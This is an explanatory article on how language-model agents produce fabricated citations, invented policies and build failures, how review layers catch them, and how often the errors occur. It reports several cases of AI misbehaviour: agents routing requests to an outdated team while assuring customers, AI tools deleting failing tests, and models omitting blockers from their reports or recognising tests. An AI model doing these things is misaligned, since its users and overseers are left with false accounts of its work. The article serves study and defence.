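# Fabricated citations, invented policies and code that does not compile: how language model agents fail in production and how review is meant to catch it

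## The three failures and what a review layer is

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and its output follows the statistical patterns of that writing. The resulting sentences are often true, but they can also be false and sound just as confident. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to AI risks from the US standards agency, treats these confident errors as a natural result of how the models work.

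An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a customer database or a code editor. Without tools, a model can only write text. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he collected 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a slightly narrower definition. It calls a system an agent only if the model chooses its own steps and tools, and a workflow if programmers fixed the sequence of steps in advance.

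The tools are ordinary software, and the model never runs them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer gives the model a list of operations and the form each operation's inputs must take. A *tool call* is a request in that form. Suppose a customer asks an online shop about a late parcel. The model requests the operation `look_up_order` with the number 4471. The shop's program runs it and adds the result, "dispatched Tuesday", to the conversation. The model may then make another request or reply to the customer, and the loop continues until it produces a final answer or reaches a limit.

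Some tools only fetch information, but others send an email, change a record, issue a refund or write a file, and with these a mistake in the agent's text becomes a wrong action. Someone who asks a chatbot a question can check the answer before acting on it. An agent in production, or real use, may have no such reader, so its reply goes straight to the customer, its brief to the court's filing system, and its code into the repository, the shared store from which a team builds its software. Errors can also compound, since each step starts from the text of the steps before it. People are still responsible for the results, and Willison objects to the idea of agents as substitute staff because only a person can answer for a mistake.

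### Three small examples

Three failures recur when nobody checks an agent's work. The miniature cases below are invented.

A lawyer asks an agent for a precedent on lost luggage. The draft brief cites *Marchetti v. Northgate Ferries*, with volume, page and year, and describes the court's holding. No court ever decided such a case. This is a *fabricated citation*, a reference to a source that does not exist. *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023, after two lawyers submitted fabricated citations to a New York court. Citing a real case with the wrong year or the wrong holding is a different fault and needs a different check.

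A customer asks a shoe shop whether boots bought in the sale can be returned. The shop's agent replies that customers may return sale goods within 14 days, for store credit only. The shop has never set a rule for sale goods. The reply contains an *invented policy*, a rule that an agent states as its organisation's own although the organisation never adopted it. The support bot of the code editor Cursor invented a policy in 2025.

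A developer asks an agent for a program that reads dates from a spreadsheet. The agent's code calls `parseAnyDate` from a date library. The library has `parseDate` and `parseDateStrict` but no `parseAnyDate`, so the compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, stops at that line with an error. This is a *build failure*, meaning that the code will not compile or will not combine with the packages it depends on to form a program that starts.

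All three details are plausible. Briefs cite cases like that one, many shops have a store-credit rule, and a well-designed library might well include the missing function.

People call all three *hallucinations*. NIST prefers *confabulation*, which it defines as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) use psychiatric definitions to argue for the same word. A hallucination is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. To confabulate is to produce incorrect details without recognising that they are incorrect, which seems closer to what happens.

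The replacement term has since acquired conflicting, narrower meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, reserves "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Its example is a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names the correct target of the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that survives every rephrasing of the question. If some rephrasing or change of settings brings out the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", which would include the sotorasib mistake. They also found that only 35% of the papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences defined it as a confident or plausible error. For anyone designing a check,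 it is more useful to ask what the output conflicts with.

### Court records, written policy and the compiler

A check needs something to compare the output with. For code this is the compiler, for a citation a catalogue of publications or court records, and for a support reply the organisation's written policy. These differ a good deal in how complete they are and how easy they are to consult.

The compiler is the best of them. It returns a result for every program, usually within seconds or minutes, and uses only some computing time. Its rejections are hard to dispute, because code it rejects by definition does not build. But it settles a narrow question. A successful build establishes that the function `parseDate` exists, not that the program reads dates correctly. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, warns reviewers in its guide to AI-generated code about code that "looks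 right" but misses the intent, and about AI tools that delete failing tests instead of fixing the fault. Some languages, including Python, do not look up function names before the program runs, so a missing function may go unnoticed until the program reaches the line that calls it.

Catalogues have gaps. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lets software compare the citations in a text with about 18 million in that database. The possible results are worth knowing, because only one of them is a clean yes:

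- The citation matches a case in the database.
- The citation is in a valid form, but the database has no match.
- The citation matches more than one case, which can happen when an abbreviation is ambiguous or when several short decisions share a page.
- The text looks like a citation, but no known series of law reports has that name ("33 Umbrella 422" is the documentation's example).

The service takes up to 250 citations in one request and 60 valid ones a minute, so it can check most briefs quickly. It does not look up statutes or law journals. "Not found" means only that the database has no such entry, and the case may still exist. Scholarly references have the same problem. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) note in *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers, that the large catalogues of papers cover different parts of the literature and that real papers are routinely missing from one or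 another of them, so a checker that treats a single missing entry as proof of fabrication will accuse honest authors.

A match is also limited evidence. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) distinguishes fake cases, which a lookup can catch, from real cases that do not support the point, which take a careful reading to catch. Identifying a case that a later court has overturned requires a citator, an index of how later decisions have treated earlier ones. Because a lookup takes less effort than a careful reading, it is tempting to stop once the lookup succeeds.

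Written policy is the weakest standard of the three. The document is easy to open, but the answer may not be in it. *PolicyBank* (2026) lists the ways a policy can fall short: it may be incomplete, inaccurate, ambiguous, underspecified or too restrictive, or it may rest on unwritten assumptions. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test in which a developer has to write the operating policy for a shop's support agent, includes such gaps by design. The developer gets company records and access to a simulated operations manager. Only the manager knows a few of the rules, and where the records disagree, only the manager knows which version is current.

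Gaps in a policy can mislead even the people who write the answer keys for tests of support agents. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined a widely discussed kind of case, in which an airline policy left open whether an agent may suggest a cabin upgrade to get around a restriction on changing a booking. The answer key allowed this in one task and ruled it out in another. One customer had asked for the upgrade and the other had refused it, but nothing in the policy made that difference decisive. Adding one sentence that did so would have produced the intended result in both tasks.

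*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) measured what agents do when a rule is missing. Its designers took a set of company documents and deleted clauses that agents needed to handle customer requests, which lowered agents' scores by a median of 15 percentage points. One of the deleted clauses named the team responsible for exports of audit logs. Without it, agents should have left the team field alone or handed the request to a person. Six of the seven groups of agents failed every request of this kind. They sent the requests to a team named only in an old note, marked as no longer applicable, and assured the customer that this team was handling the matter.

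A missing rule therefore lets the agent invent one, and it leaves the checker with nothing firm to compare the reply with. In the shoe shop, a checker can establish that the 14-day rule is not in the returns policy, but only someone at the shop can say whether the staff have followed such a rule for years without writing it down.

### How a review layer works

A *review layer* is any check between an agent's output and the people or systems that will rely on it. The layer passes the output, blocks it, returns it to the agent with a reason, or sends it to a person. Returning it is often the most productive option. For example, a compiler error showing that `parseAnyDate` does not exist lets the agent try `parseDate` instead.

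OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the instructions for its agent-building software, gives a practical example of a review layer. "Guardrails" are automatic checks on what goes into an agent, what comes out, or what passes to and from a tool. According to the same software's documentation, a guardrail on a tool can reject a call and send back a message. Developers can also require approval for sensitive actions. If the agent asks to cancel an order, for example, the software records an interruption and saves the state of the run instead of cancelling the order. A person or a policy then approves or rejects the request, even hours later, and the same run resumes.

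Where a check runs determines what it can prevent. In this software, a guardrail on final output runs only for the agent that produces that output. If a support agent issues a refund and then writes the customer an accurate note, a check on the note comes too late to stop the refund. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the effect.

A check can be a rule or lookup, a second model, or a person. Rules and lookups include compilers, searches of court records, and a line of code that refuses any refund above a set sum. They are quick and predictable, but they cover only what somebody thought to encode. A second language model can handle looser questions, such as whether a reply goes beyond the returns policy, though it can also make the same kinds of mistake as the model it is checking. Anthropic reports that screening requests with a separate model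 instance tends to work better than asking one instance to do both the task and the screening. A human reviewer may know things that are in no document. However, people are slower and more expensive, and NIST warns of *automation bias*, an excessive deference to automated systems. Many teams use several kinds of check in sequence. GitHub tells reviewers to make sure the code compiles and passes its tests before asking whether it solves the right problem.

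### Measuring a check

Four numbers measure how well a check performs. For example, a checker might review 1,000 citations, 20 of them fake, and flag 18 of the fakes and 98 of the 980 real ones.

- The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are faulty before any check: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- The *detection rate* is the share of faulty outputs that the check flags: 18 of 20, or 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound outputs that the check wrongly flags: 98 of 980, or 10%.
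- *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are really faulty: 18 of 116, or about 16%.

Precision follows from the other three by Bayes' rule:

precision = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ [detection rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a checker catches nine in ten fake citations and wrongly flags one in ten real ones. If 2% of the citations are fake, more than five out of six of its flags are false alarms, because real citations vastly outnumber fakes. If 20% are fake, the same checker's precision, or share of correct flags, rises to about 69%. Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for papers at a scientific conference. At that rate, the best independent checkers in the *HALLMARK* test produced one true find for every six to ten flags, and somebody has to look into each flag before accusing an author. This is hardly a problem with a compiler, because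 its false-positive rate is close to zero and nearly every rejection points to a real fault, however rare faults are.

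## Why a model supplies a false detail instead of stopping

How often an agent makes these errors depends largely on how its developers trained the model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, developers then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions, partly by rewarding good answers. Both stages can encourage a model to make up a detail it doesn't know.

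### Common forms and rare facts

During pretraining, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every fragment of text that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that fragment, so it is very large if the model treated the fragment as nearly impossible. When the model has not learned a detail, the expected penalty is lowest if it spreads its probability over everything that would fit.

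In a legal brief, a case name usually comes with a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page number and a year. This pattern appears very often in the model's training data, but the page on which one minor ferry case begins may appear in a single document, or in none. So the model learns very well that a citation needs a page number, but almost nothing about which number is right for that case. It also learns that "within" in a returns policy is followed by a number of days, and that functions in a date library often have names starting with `parse`.

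Spreading probability across many possible page numbers is sensible for prediction, but when the model writes, the software has to pick one. The reader then sees a single page number, with no sign that hundreds of others were about as likely. Lawyers also rarely write "I do not know the page" in a brief, so the model's training data contains few examples of that alternative.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an example close to a fabricated citation. They asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year, all of them wrong, though the titles were plausible for a computer scientist. Two of the models also named the wrong university.

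### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues, of OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that such errors follow from ordinary statistics. They start with sorting statements into valid and invalid, a task that looks easier than writing. Half of the statements are true ones from the training text, and half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors.

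Any language model can do this sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are 364 plausible errors, for example, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/364 and reject it otherwise. For a model fresh from pretraining, called a *base model*, the authors prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of plausible errors) − δ

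Here δ measures *calibration*, or how well the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. It is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof considers the two ways in which sorting can go wrong:

1. The sorter accepts an error. The model must then give that error a probability above the threshold, so it will sometimes write it. The more errors the sorter accepts, the more often the model writes one.
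2. The sorter rejects a true statement. If much of the true text lies below the threshold and the model is calibrated, much of the model's own output must also come from below the threshold. True statements can supply little of that output when they are few and each has a tiny probability. Errors have to supply the rest.

Each kind of mistake concerns half of the pile, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

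Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold, so the sorter rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test cases, so the sorter's error rate is one half. With no calibration gap, the formula gives a minimum error rate for the model of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

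"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts a model is missing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Facts that appear once in the training text are like those 20 butterflies. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not be on the birthdays it saw once, because these are only used to estimate how many others it never saw.

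The full theorem subtracts correction terms, which matter when there are few training examples. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum in the birthday case falls from 20% to about 8% with one million examples and to about 18% with 100 million.

### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users' questions resemble those in training, and that every fact has only one wording. These assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues point out that relaxing them should produce more errors, so the theorem's lower bound on errors still holds.

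A more restrictive assumption is that the correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. This suits birthdays and page numbers, but it suits function names less well, because programmers follow conventions and a model that has learned them will often guess correctly. Invented policies fit worst, because whether "within 14 days" is false depends on what the shop decided, and the framework leaves out errors that nobody can judge from the question and answer alone.

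Whether a statement counts as a hallucination also depends on how the theory defines truth. Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of the theory in 2024, which did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that the 2024 version treats anything the source of the training documents can produce as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version allows for valid statements that the training text lacks.

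The result covers well-calibrated base models and does not show that agents must always invent things. Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can do much less than a language model. Other theorists they cite have found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

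Missing facts are only one cause of error. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, and finding it takes no obscure knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, which could teach a model to admit ignorance, often teaches it to guess instead. Developers want high scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule a guess never scores less than "I don't know", and it sometimes scores more. They found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores a model on whether its repairs to real software work. A model that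 reports it could not find the fault gets the same zero as one that submits a repair that fails.

They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which does not match its own formula.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to decline. The table shows the expected score at several confidence levels.

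| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic is correct, but it describes an ideal test-taker. It takes evidence from real models to establish how much of their guessing comes from such tests, and the paper has no experiment that trains the same model under both grading rules and compares the results. Developers also have other reasons to discourage "I don't know", since customers will not pay for a support agent that keeps saying it.

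It is also unclear how confident a model should have to be before it answers. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the real harm, which varies too much between uses for a general test. A company with a single support agent can set a threshold more easily, because it can estimate what a wrong promise costs and what it costs to pass a customer to a colleague. But the threshold is only useful if the agent's confidence matches how often it is right. In a comparison reprinted in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards.

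### A familiar name

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, for the point at which it either answers or declines. They traced *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and how these features affect one another.

In this model, declining to answer is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress it. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for his name suppressed the default and the model answered basketball. When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the model declined to answer. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin played chess.

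The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. They attribute the error to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, although the model could not recall any of his papers. Recognising a name can therefore switch off the refusal even when the model does not know the requested fact.

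This is more direct evidence than a theory about test scores, because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and the answer changed with it. But they studied only one fairly old model, and they say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If current models work similarly, a well-known court or a popular code library may be a riskier subject than an obscure one, since the model is less likely to decline to answer.

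### How much current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that distinguishes between guessing and ignorance in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law and software engineering. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A revised version in October 2026 dropped the questions that had become too easy.

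Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it can be high even if the model is rarely wrong overall. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines 12 has a rate of 18 in 30, or 60%. A second model that answers 30 correctly, gets 7 wrong and declines 63 has a rate of 7 in 70, or 10%. Yet when they do give an answer, the two models are wrong about equally often, 20% and 19% of the time.

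The results for autumn 2026 vary widely. The figures for the GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' October article on Carbon, and the rest are from its results page. "Effort" is a setting for how much work a model does before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Hallucination rate |
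|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

At their highest settings, Carbon and Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but Opus is far more likely to guess, so general ability does not explain the gap. This suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing and still have a strong model. The results also fit the claim that guessing depends on what training rewards, but they do not show whether Google reduced guessing by changing those rewards or by some other method.

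A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a program that declined every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives refusals zero. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 in the scheme above, so guessing raises the expected score if the guess is more likely right than wrong.

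Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on this measure with 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The difference implies that it answers about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. It therefore guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, and scores higher because it answers more questions correctly. For a court filing, where one false case can do serious damage, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer is probably much too low.

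### Gaps in an agent's work

AA-Omniscience tests a model's knowledge without search. An agent can look things up, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination. But they add that ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search does not produce a confident answer. Gaps in knowledge can also lead to bad searches. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools). A model without this knowledge may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

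Suppose an agent is writing the lost-luggage brief and its search of court records fails because the database is down. Its next step is to draft the argument, which needs a precedent. The agent still has its instruction to write the brief and knows what a citation looks like, so it invents *Marchetti v. Northgate Ferries*. A later step copies the case from the draft, where it looks like any other citation, into a summary for the client. By then, the only trace of the problem is an error message several steps back. The agents in *Context2Agent Bench* did something similar when they replaced a deleted rule with a team name from an outdated note.

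An honest final report would mention the failed search. OpenAI tests for this. Its safety report on an October 2026 update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists evaluations called "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the next month, reports that the two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions.

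The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such tests show the full extent of the problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the models' safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and expects test results to become more misleading over time. In line with OpenAI's result, Artificial Analysis found that Sol scored 14 points lower than the previous version on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. These omissions may be partly due to brevity, since OpenAI advertises that the new models use fewer words, and leaving out a fact is less serious than concealing a failure.

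The effect of the Codex instructions is encouraging, because adding a few sentences to a prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model. Developers who use the same models in their own agents would have to write similar instructions. They can also have ordinary software search the log of tool calls for errors and attach any it finds to the final report. A reviewer would then learn that the court database was down, even if the agent didn't mention it.

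## Fabricated citations: how they arise and how common they are

Fabricated citations are the best documented of the three failures. An invented returns policy may survive only in a private chat log, but legal briefs and research papers stay on record, and anyone can check their sources years later. Researchers have checked well over a hundred million references. Their estimates of how common fabrication is vary widely, partly because they count different faults as fabrication.

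### Four kinds of false citation

Suppose an agent is writing about lost luggage on ferries. In this made-up example, "Baggage Claims at Sea", a 2016 article by the economist Dana Whitlock, found that ferry companies paid 40% of the claims they received.

The easiest error to notice is an entirely invented work. For example, an agent might cite "Passenger Luggage and the Duty of Care" by P. Harlow and S. Trent, in *Ferry Law Quarterly*. The article, its authors and the journal do not exist, so a search for any part of the reference finds nothing. Some real examples are cruder. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a citation checker on confirmed fakes from a machine-learning conference, some of which listed "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors.

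The agent may instead credit Whitlock with "Lost Luggage and Carrier Liability" (2019), which Whitlock never wrote. This is harder to notice, because a reader who knows the field recognises the name. One would also expect this error from the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the model's default refusal. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in scientific papers. Many of the non-existent works were credited to invented people, but the credited authors who matched a real person had published 68.8% more than authors in comparable real references.

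A citation that gives wrong details for a real work is harder still to recognize as fabricated. The agent cites "Baggage Claims at Sea" but dates it 2011 or names the wrong author. A reader who looks it up will find the article and may blame careless typing, sometimes correctly. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, describes a citation that is hard to blame on typing. The title and conference were right, but every author was wrong. The listed authors were all prominent in the field and had published nothing together that year.

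Some fabricated legal citations attach an invented case name to the volume and page of a real, unrelated case. Anyone who looks up only the volume and page will find a real case.

The hardest citation error to notice is citing a real work that does not support the claim. The agent cites Whitlock's article, with every detail correct, as evidence that ferry companies pay most claims. The article found that they pay 40%, but only a reader who opens it will see this. *Is this Citation on Point?*, a study of legal citations, notes that most tests of models for legal work overlook this kind of error. Zhao and colleagues believe this error is also more common than citing works that do not exist.

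Only the Harlow and Trent article and the 2019 Whitlock article are fabricated citations in the strict sense. Most of the large counts are meant to measure the two kinds of fabrication these articles illustrate.

### Citing from memory

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models without search tools for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. When the models had to recall papers from memory, the prompt required them to list at least eight and to cite only papers they were confident existed. Naser then checked 69,557 citations against three large catalogues.

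Each citation received a score out of 100, with the title weighted at 60% and the authors and year at 20% each. Naser counted citations that scored at least 80 as real and the rest as hallucinated. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% under that rule.

This threshold was too strict. Of the citations it rejected, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and 71 were real. The table therefore also gives the rates with a threshold of 65.

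| Model | Hallucinated, threshold 80 | Hallucinated, threshold 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

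Across all ten models, the looser rule cuts the rate from about 42% to about 17%. Only 6.0% of the rejected citations, or roughly 2.5% of all citations, resembled nothing in the catalogues. Most of the rest were distorted versions of real titles. The scoring could also wrongly accept a reference like the one from computing education, with every author wrong, because an exact title and the right year are enough for 80 points.

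The pattern of errors fits the account of rare facts in the previous section. By the strict rule, models did best on AI research (26.6% hallucinated), which is widely available online, and worst on structural engineering (50.1%), much of which is in subscription journals. They also did worse when Naser asked for recent advances (74.1%) than for the most influential papers (55.0%), which other authors cite often. Both figures are well above the overall average, probably because that average includes prompts that gave the model a list of real papers to choose from.

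Agreement between models was a strong sign that a work existed. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a catalogue entry, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced. If a model invents a title by picking one of hundreds of plausible options, another model is unlikely to pick the same one.

Naser also ran an "unprompted" condition, in which models explained the same topics without a request for references and were explicitly told not to cite papers or authors. None of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations induce the fabrication, but the result shows that the models followed instructions. It doesn't show whether an agent drafting a brief would add citations if its instructions didn't mention them.

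Naser tested ten small or mid-sized models, leaving out the developers' largest models and those that specialise in reasoning. The rates are best read as a baseline for a cheap model that works from memory. Newer versions were not always better. GPT-5-mini was far more accurate than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5 under both thresholds.

### Citing with a search tool

An agent with search can copy a reference instead of recalling it. Once it has found the catalogue entry for "Baggage Claims at Sea", the title, author and year are in the conversation, so it is much less likely to invent a work.

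Search does less to stop the agent from misusing a real work. A search engine looks for documents that match a query, and a document on the right subject may contradict the agent's claim. Suppose the search returns Whitlock's title and two lines of the introduction, without the 40% figure. The agent still has to write a sentence about what the article found, and it can invent a plausible finding, just as it would invent a missing page number. The risk is greater if the agent has already drafted the argument and is only looking for a source to cite.

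UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that early legal research tools from the two main American legal publishers hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, even though they searched real legal databases. The tools have changed since, so these figures are out of date. They are also hard to compare with figures given as shares of citations.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that more recent systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. They tested eight models with search and two *deep research agents*, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report. They counted a dead address as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had never saved a copy, and as stale if it had.

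Each system hallucinated between 3.0% and 13.3% of its addresses. Of the two research agents, Google's had a rate of 13.3% and OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5%. Their combined rate was 10.7%, against 4.8% for the models with simple search, but Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses. The longer research process may well have increased fabrication in Google's agent, since the model behind it, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 4.8% with simple search, but OpenAI's agent shows that longer research does not have to have this effect. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they had no access to its internal design.

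A larger test put 2,177 expert-written questions to three models. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, or about four per answer. The dead-link rate was 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include links that once worked.

Checking web addresses is only a rough way to check sources. The agent may cite a real article at a garbled address, or a real page that the archive missed, and both would count as hallucinated. A working link may still lead to a page that has nothing to do with the claim. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for models in use at the end of 2026.

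### 111 million references

People can check a model's references before they publish, so testing models alone is a poor way to estimate how many fabricated references get published. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues set out to measure this by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three mainly host *preprints*, papers that authors post before a journal has reviewed them: arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles.

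They first searched for each title in an index built from two large catalogues and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% without a match. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and labelled those they still could not find "unmatched".

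Some unmatched references are genuine works that the catalogues lack or whose titles the software misread. Such cases existed before anyone had a chatbot, and in all four collections the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used this as their baseline and treated the later increase as the effect of language models:

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share expected from the years before 2023

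The increase began in 2023 and was steepest from mid-2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Collection | Papers examined | References examined | Hallucinated share | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
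| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but almost two thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central because it publishes so much more. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued until December.

The rates in the four collections are all below 2%, far lower than in tests of models alone. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments between 2023 and 2025 in which 19.9% to 91.4% of model-generated references were hallucinated. Most references in a paper probably do not come from a model, and authors presumably remove some of the fake references a model gives them.

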